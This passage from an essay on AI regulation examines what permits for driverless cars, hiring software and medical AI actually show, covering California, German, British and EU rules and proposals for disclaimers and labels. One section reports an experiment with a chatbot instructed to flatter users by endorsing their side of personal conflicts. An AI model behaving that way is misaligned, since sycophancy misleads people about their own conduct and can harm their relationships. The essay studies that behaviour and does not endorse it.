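A company can lack a permit for reasons unrelated to how well its cars drive. Under California DMV rules, an unfinished application expires a year after the company first submitted it. A car without a steering wheel or pedals must meet every applicable federal standard or have an exemption. The DMV can suspend a permit if a company is late reporting a new telephone number. Other companies haven't applied for a permit. According to a California State Assembly paper, 36 companies had permits to test with a safety driver, but only six had received one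 to test without. The rest may be unready or short of money, or may want to sell driver-assistance features instead of driverless cars.

Even a refusal on the merits can be wrong, because no examiner measures risk perfectly. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on giving AI agents protected access, models a certifier who sees an agent's true risk plus a random error. Suppose the risk limit is 10 and the error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. The certifier would wrongly refuse 16% of systems with a true risk of 8 and wrongly pass 16% of systems with a true risk of 12.

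The certifier could be more cautious and require a reading below 8. The dangerous system would then pass only about 2% of the time, but the acceptable one would fail half the time. This would make a certificate much stronger evidence that a system is acceptable, but a refusal much weaker evidence that it is dangerous. If the two systems were equally common, the chance that a refused system was acceptable would rise from about one in six to one in three. So observers should be slower to condemn a company for a refusal when they know the regulator is strict.

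### How a permit ages

A permit is evidence about the system that officials considered, and AI systems change quickly. California's deployment permit still applies after routine software updates, and the rules require a privately owned car to have the available updates before the company lets it drive itself.

This is sensible, since nobody would be safer if cars kept running old software. But it makes the permit weaker evidence about the car as it runs today. Suppose a system has a 75% chance of meeting a standard on the day it gets the permit, and each update has a 5% chance of breaking a system that meets the standard and a 5% chance of fixing one that doesn't. After eight updates, the chance that the system meets the standard is about 61%. With further updates it keeps moving towards 50%, which was the chance before the permit.

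If updates fixed more than they broke, the system would tend to improve and might end up well above 75%. The old permit would still become less informative, because the observer's confidence would rest on the company's record with updates. A permit also becomes outdated faster for some standards than for others. A company's insurance may stay the same for years, while an afternoon of retraining can change how hiring software treats women.

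### What a permit still in force adds

A permit becomes weaker evidence as it ages, but continuing supervision can make up for some of that loss. Suppose a regulator restricts 60% of dangerous systems within a year, and 5% of sound ones. A year without restrictions then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4, in favor of soundness, which raises a 75% chance that the system is sound to about 88%. If the regulator restricted only 2% of dangerous systems and 1% of sound ones, a year without restrictions would leave the chance at about 75%. TRUSTe's two revocations in ten years look more like the second kind of supervision.

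Reporting duties make an absence of reported problems more informative. A company with a California deployment permit must tell the DMV when it has had no collisions in a reporting period, so officials can distinguish a clean record from a missing report. It must also send the DMV a copy of any federal safety defect report on the day it files the original. But these duties concern safety, and a company could mishandle bystanders' video for years without the problem appearing in the reports.

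On November 11, 2026, the DMV amended Waymo's deployment permit to keep its driverless cars off California's freeways, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three of the cars had driven into a closed construction area on Highway 101, and that the DMV said such incursions kept happening despite corrective measures. Waymo said the Highway 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions. In another incident, a Waymo tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280.

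Anyone who took the original permit as proof that the cars could handle freeways should reconsider, especially since Potter notes that safety problems had halted Waymo's freeway rides in California for the second time that year. The restriction is informative outside the state too. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo also stopped using freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, although the DMV has no authority there.

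The restriction is much weaker evidence about Waymo's cars on city streets. The DMV could have suspended the whole permit but chose to restrict only one type of road, which suggests that officials did not think the serious fault they had just found made the cars too dangerous elsewhere. The restriction will stay until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. State rules require the company to submit data showing how it has done so. If the DMV then lifts the restriction, the permit will be better evidence about construction zones than it was before, because officials will have examined that danger.

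## What would make permits better evidence of ethical conduct?

Officials could examine more of what people care about before granting a permit, or regulators and companies could claim less about what the current examination shows. Claiming less is cheaper and could start almost at once, but it changes only what people believe about a product. More testing could also improve the product, although checking whether a system follows an ethical rule is often harder than writing the rule into law.

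### Germany's rule on whose life counts

Some permits already depend on ethical rules. In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed a commission on the ethics of automated driving, chaired by a former constitutional judge and including lawyers and philosophers. It published 20 guidelines in 2017. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, describes the commission's report as the basis of Germany's 2021 law on driverless cars.

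That law added section 1e to the Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 1909). The section requires driverless cars to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If harm is unavoidable, the system must put human life ahead of everything else, such as property. If the car can't avoid endangering one person or another, the system must not weigh their lives by personal characteristics. An English summary by the Library of Congress (2021) gives age, sex, and physical or mental constitution as examples.

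Under the Bundesministerium der Justiz's ordinance *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), a car that can save its passengers only by endangering other people's lives may not treat those people's protection as less important than its passengers'. This constrains manufacturers. Kirchmair recounts that a Mercedes representative had said the company's self-driving cars would put their owners' safety before that of pedestrians. California's rules don't require officials to consider how a car weighs its passengers' safety against other people's.

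In Germany, the manufacturer has to make a binding declaration that its car meets the requirements. The Federal Motor Transport Authority then checks this using the company's safety plan, a description of how the car works and any further information the authority requests. It can also bring in outside experts. Once the cars are on sale, the authority can demand access to their software and algorithms, and it must revoke the permit if the declaration was false. The manufacturer needs approval for changes to the car before using them, so a German permit should go out of date more slowly than a Californian one.

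The rule about personal characteristics is still hard to check. Officials can't rely on observing real crashes in which a car must endanger one person or another, because such crashes are too rare. The manufacturer also can't comply simply by making the car unable to tell a child from an adult. The ordinance requires the car to predict how the people around it will move, and a child is more likely to run into the road. The car may therefore use a person's apparent age to decide when to slow down, but not to decide whom to hit. In software that has learned to drive from examples, there may be no single line of code that separates those two decisions.

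Officials could ask for pairs of simulated crashes that are identical except that an adult in one is a child in the other. If the car's choice depended on age in 1% of pairs, a test with 300 pairs would have about a 95% chance of revealing this dependence at least once (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But this works only if the simulated child is realistic enough for the car's sensors, and someone would have to repeat the test for sex, disability and every other relevant characteristic.

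Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022) point out in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* that the law doesn't define "personal characteristic". They ask whether a car may hit a jaywalker instead of somebody who is obeying the law, since breaking a traffic rule may or may not count as one. A permit can't be evidence that a car handles this case ethically if manufacturers and officials don't know what the rule requires.

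The German permit also has limits. The transport authority doesn't examine whether the manufacturer complies with data protection law, because the ordinance leaves that to the data protection regulator. For the pedestrian in San Francisco, a permit like Germany's would be better evidence about her safety, but still little evidence about the video.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a general benchmark instead of rules for particular dilemmas. The government must write a statement of safety principles and use it to judge whether a car can drive itself safely. The principles must aim for cars that drive at least as safely as "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall. British courts already use a similar standard to decide whether a person has driven carelessly.

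The British benchmark is more demanding than matching the average driver. Suppose people cause ten serious crashes in every 100 million miles, and drunk, tired or distracted drivers cause four of those while covering a tenth of the distance. The other drivers cause six crashes in 90 million miles, or about 6.7 per 100 million. A car that caused eight per 100 million would be safer than the average driver but would not meet the benchmark.

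The benchmark specifies what officials should compare the car with, which California's "unreasonable risk" standard leaves open. But it is hard to prove that a car meets the benchmark. By the same reasoning as for California's test miles, a company would need about 45 million miles without a serious crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate was below 6.7. Officials will therefore have to rely partly on simulations and on what happens after launch. For this reason, the Act requires the government to monitor authorised cars and report each year on how well they perform against the principles.

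As with pulse oximeters, a good average can hide worse results for one group, such as wheelchair users. The principles could therefore require separate results for different groups.

In the summer of 2025, the government asked for evidence on what the principles should contain, and it planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, the benchmark in 2026 was still a target for the people drafting the principles, and no British permit yet showed that a car had met it.

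### Assessing the use as well as the product

Article 27 of the EU AI Act covers something that a product permit tends to miss, which is how a particular organisation uses a system. The same software might do little harm in an office where staff check every result, and a lot in one where nobody does. Once the high-risk rules apply, certain organisations must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. They have to describe:

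- how, how often and for how long they will use it;
- which groups of people it is likely to affect, and how it could harm them;
- how staff will oversee it;
- what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

The duty to do an assessment applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess people's credit or to price life and health insurance. A private employer that buys hiring software usually doesn't have to do one.

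The organisation sends its results to the market surveillance authority but doesn't need the authority's approval, so effects on rights are declared rather than checked. A benefits office could describe the risk to disabled claimants accurately, propose a weak remedy and start using the system the next day. The assessment still has some value because officials who later investigate a complaint can compare what the office foresaw with what it did. Assessments would be better evidence if the authority examined a random sample and published its findings, since an outsider might then read any organisation's assessment.

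### Making the developer prove its case

Malgieri and Pasquale (2023) go much further in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, proposing that high-risk AI be unlawful until its developer has justified it to a public authority. The developer would have to show that the system is secure, accurate, non-discriminatory, appropriate for its purpose and open to correction. The authority would publish the justification or a summary of it. Malgieri and Pasquale would start with the largest companies' most troubling practices, perhaps with systems that affect more than a million people, and suggest that licence fees could help pay for the regulators.

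The main change is that the company, rather than the authority, would lose when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a company tests its hiring software on 200 qualified men and 200 equally qualified women, and it passes 30% of the men and 24% of the women. The gap is six percentage points, but with so few people the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 15. An authority couldn't use this test to prove that the software is biased, because there may be no gap at all, and the company couldn't use it to prove that any gap is below five points. Today the software stays on sale, whereas under Malgieri and Pasquale's proposal it would stay off the market until the company had done a larger test. Companies would then have a reason to look for problems that they may now prefer not to know about.

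Malgieri and Pasquale also argue that stopping a product after launch can hurt the people it was meant to protect. When Italy's data protection authority blocked the companion chatbot Replika in 2023, some users who had become attached to it were distressed. Examining a product before launch would avoid the choice between leaving a harmful product in use and taking it away from people who depend on it.

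In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues doubt that regulators can do this kind of work. Pre-market tests work best when they resemble real use, as crash tests do, but a general-purpose model has no single use to imitate. Because models are updated often, regulators would have to decide which updates require a new application. An agency would also need scarce technical staff, and developers abroad could evade its rules. Large companies can afford licences more easily than small ones and may shape the requirements to suit themselves.

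The objection about unknown uses is strong against licensing a model like the one behind ChatGPT, but weaker against Malgieri and Pasquale's proposal, which follows the AI Act in defining most high-risk systems by their use. An examiner knows what hiring software, for example, is supposed to do. The objection about staff is harder to answer, and Malgieri and Pasquale leave the cost of a first version of their scheme for later work. If an agency has to license thousands of systems with a few dozen experts, it will probably pass nearly all of them after a quick look at their paperwork. Such a licence would have a likelihood ratio close to one but look more official than a company's own declaration, so the public might be worse informed than before.

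Guha and colleagues cite studies in which occupational licensing improved the quality of some previously unregulated health care work, and others in which increasingly strict requirements brought diminishing gains. If AI licensing works similarly, a modest outside check of hiring software, which can now be sold without one, would do more good than another layer of review for products that are already reviewed thoroughly.

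### Whose ethics would the state test?

A state that tests AI systems for ethics must choose which ethical standards to apply. Suppose a driverless car must hit either one person or five. Kirchmair reports that most people in a large online experiment thought it should save the five, and that many similar studies have found the same. Germany's ethics commission and constitutional court have opposed weighing lives against one another. Kriebitz and colleagues think the 2021 law probably follows the court's view, but say it should make this clear. Kirchmair, by contrast, thinks the state's duty to protect life may even require cars to take the number of lives into account.

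If Germany required cars to ignore how many people they could save, a car that saved the five would fail the test, even though most people in those studies would want it to pass. A permit would then show that a car complied with one respectable moral view, so people who held another view could not treat it as proof of ethical conduct. The problem can get much worse when a government that doesn't answer to voters chooses the values, as with China's chatbot tests, which include political obedience.

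Guha and colleagues point out that goals people agree on separately can conflict. For example, better privacy can make discrimination harder to detect, and some mathematical definitions of fairness can't all be satisfied at once. A single pass mark for "ethical AI" would settle these trade-offs for everyone, probably without much public debate.

But if the legislature doesn't decide how the car behaves, the manufacturer will. Kirchmair argues that companies have no right to make such life-and-death decisions for other people. That argument is convincing for rules with wide support, such as not valuing people's lives by sex. Where people disagree, the permit could require the company to publish its choice without prescribing one. A car's permit might record whether its behavior depends on the number of people at risk, and observers could then judge the car by their own values.

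### Rules about advertising

Companies could start by claiming less in their advertising. Section 228.32 of California's deployment rules lets a company advertise a car as autonomous only if the car meets the state's definition and the manufacturer has a deployment permit. The British Act creates two offences. The first covers misuse of words that the government may reserve for cars it has authorised. In 2025 the government consulted on terms such as "self-driving" and "driverless". The second covers business communications likely to confuse drivers about whether an unauthorised car can safely drive itself.

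These rules would help with names like "Full Self-Driving", and with any "Robotaxi" that has a person at the wheel. They also make permits slightly more informative, because a buyer who sees the word "self-driving" can infer that the company has a permit. But they are aimed mainly at companies without one. A company with a permit can call its car self-driving and also imply that the state has approved how it handles video. General laws against misleading advertising may apply, but someone has to notice the claim and prove that it is misleading.

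The FDA's misbranding rule, 21 CFR 807.97, comes closer to what is needed because it forbids companies from presenting a clearance as official approval. Regulators of driverless cars and hiring software could adopt a broader version that forbids companies, when they mention a permit, from suggesting that officials examined anything they didn't. To enforce it, regulators would need a clear public record of what officials had examined.

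### Printing the scope on the permit

Regulators could add a short statement to every permit explaining what they did and did not review. California's might read: "The state has reviewed the company's evidence that this vehicle does not pose an unreasonable risk of accidents, but not how the company uses video of people outside the vehicle." The certificate for a product like BriefCase could state that officials compared its accuracy with an older product's but did not examine whether patients live longer.

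A trial suggests this would work, since one or two sentences about what FDA approval leaves uncertain changed many participants' choices between drugs. But those participants had the explanation in front of them when they chose, whereas users of a Chinese chatbot may see its registration number without the regulator's disclaimer. A statement of scope should therefore appear wherever the company displays or mentions the permit, including on the car door and in the app. The regulator should write it, because a company would have an incentive to make the second sentence vague.

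A graded label could give more detail in less space. In interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap*, researchers showed 16 people, most of whom worked with AI, prototype labels that summarised a model's performance and energy use. The labels were modelled on the EU's energy labels for household appliances. Participants liked their simplicity, and one said it was like shopping for a washing machine, "very consumer-friendly, if what it says is true". They disagreed about whether companies should certify themselves. The labels also made some participants pay more attention to energy use, which suggests people may care more about what a label measures and forget what it leaves out.

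Energy use is easy to grade because everybody measures it in the same units, but consent and redress have no common unit. A single overall grade would also let a good score on one standard hide a bad score on another. A robotaxi that got five out of five on seven standards and one out of five on privacy would still average 4.5. It would be safer to give each of the eight standards its own line and state whether officials checked it, the company declared it or nobody assessed it.

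Even a label that shows which ethical requirements a permit doesn't cover could mislead people. In de Almeida and colleagues' experiment, a label that listed seven ethical requirements raised trust more than a simple one did. A long list might reassure some people who don't read the words "not covered" beside half of the items. Researchers should test the label on ordinary users before a regulator adopts it.

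### Does telling people change what they do?

A recent chatbot experiment is a reason to be cautious about disclaimers in general. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label, and a second saw a banner stating only that the chatbot was AI. A third group's banner added that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The fourth group saw the same warning, plus a statement that such flattery had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

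Telling people that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. The two stronger warnings made people trust it less, think it less objective and feel less inclined to use it again, but these effects were small. The largest, on moral trust in the chatbot, was 0.18 standard deviations, so the average person who saw the warning trusted it less than about 57% of people who saw no label did. Neither warning clearly made people less sure that they had been in the right, or more willing to apologise or make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings may give "a false sense of protection".

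The difference between the warnings' effects on people's opinions of the chatbot and on its influence is smaller than it sounds. The strongest warning reduced people's belief that they were in the right by 0.09 standard deviations, nearly as much as the 0.11 by which it reduced the chatbot's perceived objectivity. Only the effect on perceived objectivity was statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval for the other effect reached 0.20, and the researchers had decided before the study that 0.15 would be large enough to matter. The experiment shows that the warnings had no large effect on people's judgement of their own conduct, but it can't rule out a modest one.

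A statement of scope also needs to achieve less than these warnings. It only has to correct a belief about what officials examined, not help people resist flattery in the middle of a conversation. The warnings did change people's beliefs about the product. The experiment is more worrying for regulators who would use a disclaimer instead of examining a system. Telling the San Francisco pedestrian that nobody has checked what happens to the video would make her better informed, but it wouldn't stop the car from filming her.

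### Checks by buyers

Buyers can examine some of what a permit leaves out. A hospital considering a cleared product like BriefCase can run it on its own past scans, compare the results with what its radiologists found, and count the false alarms staff would have had to handle. This tests the product on the hospital's own patients and equipment, which the FDA's review can't do, and the hospital can repeat the test after each update.

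Many hospitals do some of this. In a survey that Paige Nong and colleagues published in *Health Affairs* in 2025, 61% of the American hospitals that used predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested for bias. The survey wasn't limited to FDA-cleared products, and a hospital could count a fairly superficial check as a test.

A single hospital often has too few patients to test the software for fairness. Suppose its records include 15 Black patients with bleeding in the brain, and the software catches 14 of them. The detection rate is 93%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 68% to nearly 100%, so the software could be missing almost a third of such cases. If ten similar hospitals pooled their results and the software caught 141 of 150, the interval would narrow to between about 89% and 97%. The American College of Radiology runs a registry that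 collects results from many sites, and a regulator could make such reporting a condition of the permit.

Buyers are also better at finding problems that affect them than problems that affect other people. A hospital has good reason to care whether software misses bleeds. An employer wants software that picks good workers, but may never find out about the good applicants the software rejected. Robotaxi passengers don't suffer from what the company does with video of people on the pavement. So examination by officials is harder to replace for problems that affect people outside the transaction.

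Anyone who has to rely on a permit, whether as a buyer, a journalist or a member of the public, can learn most of what it is worth by asking:

- Which version of the product did officials consider, and for what use?
- For each of the eight standards, did an outsider check it, did the company declare it, or did nobody look?
- Did the outsider run tests, read the full results or only read the company's summary?
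- How would a product that failed the standard have been caught?
- Could the company have chosen an easier route to the market?
- What must it report now, and has the regulator restricted the permit since granting it?
- Where can other people read the evidence and the reasons for the decision?
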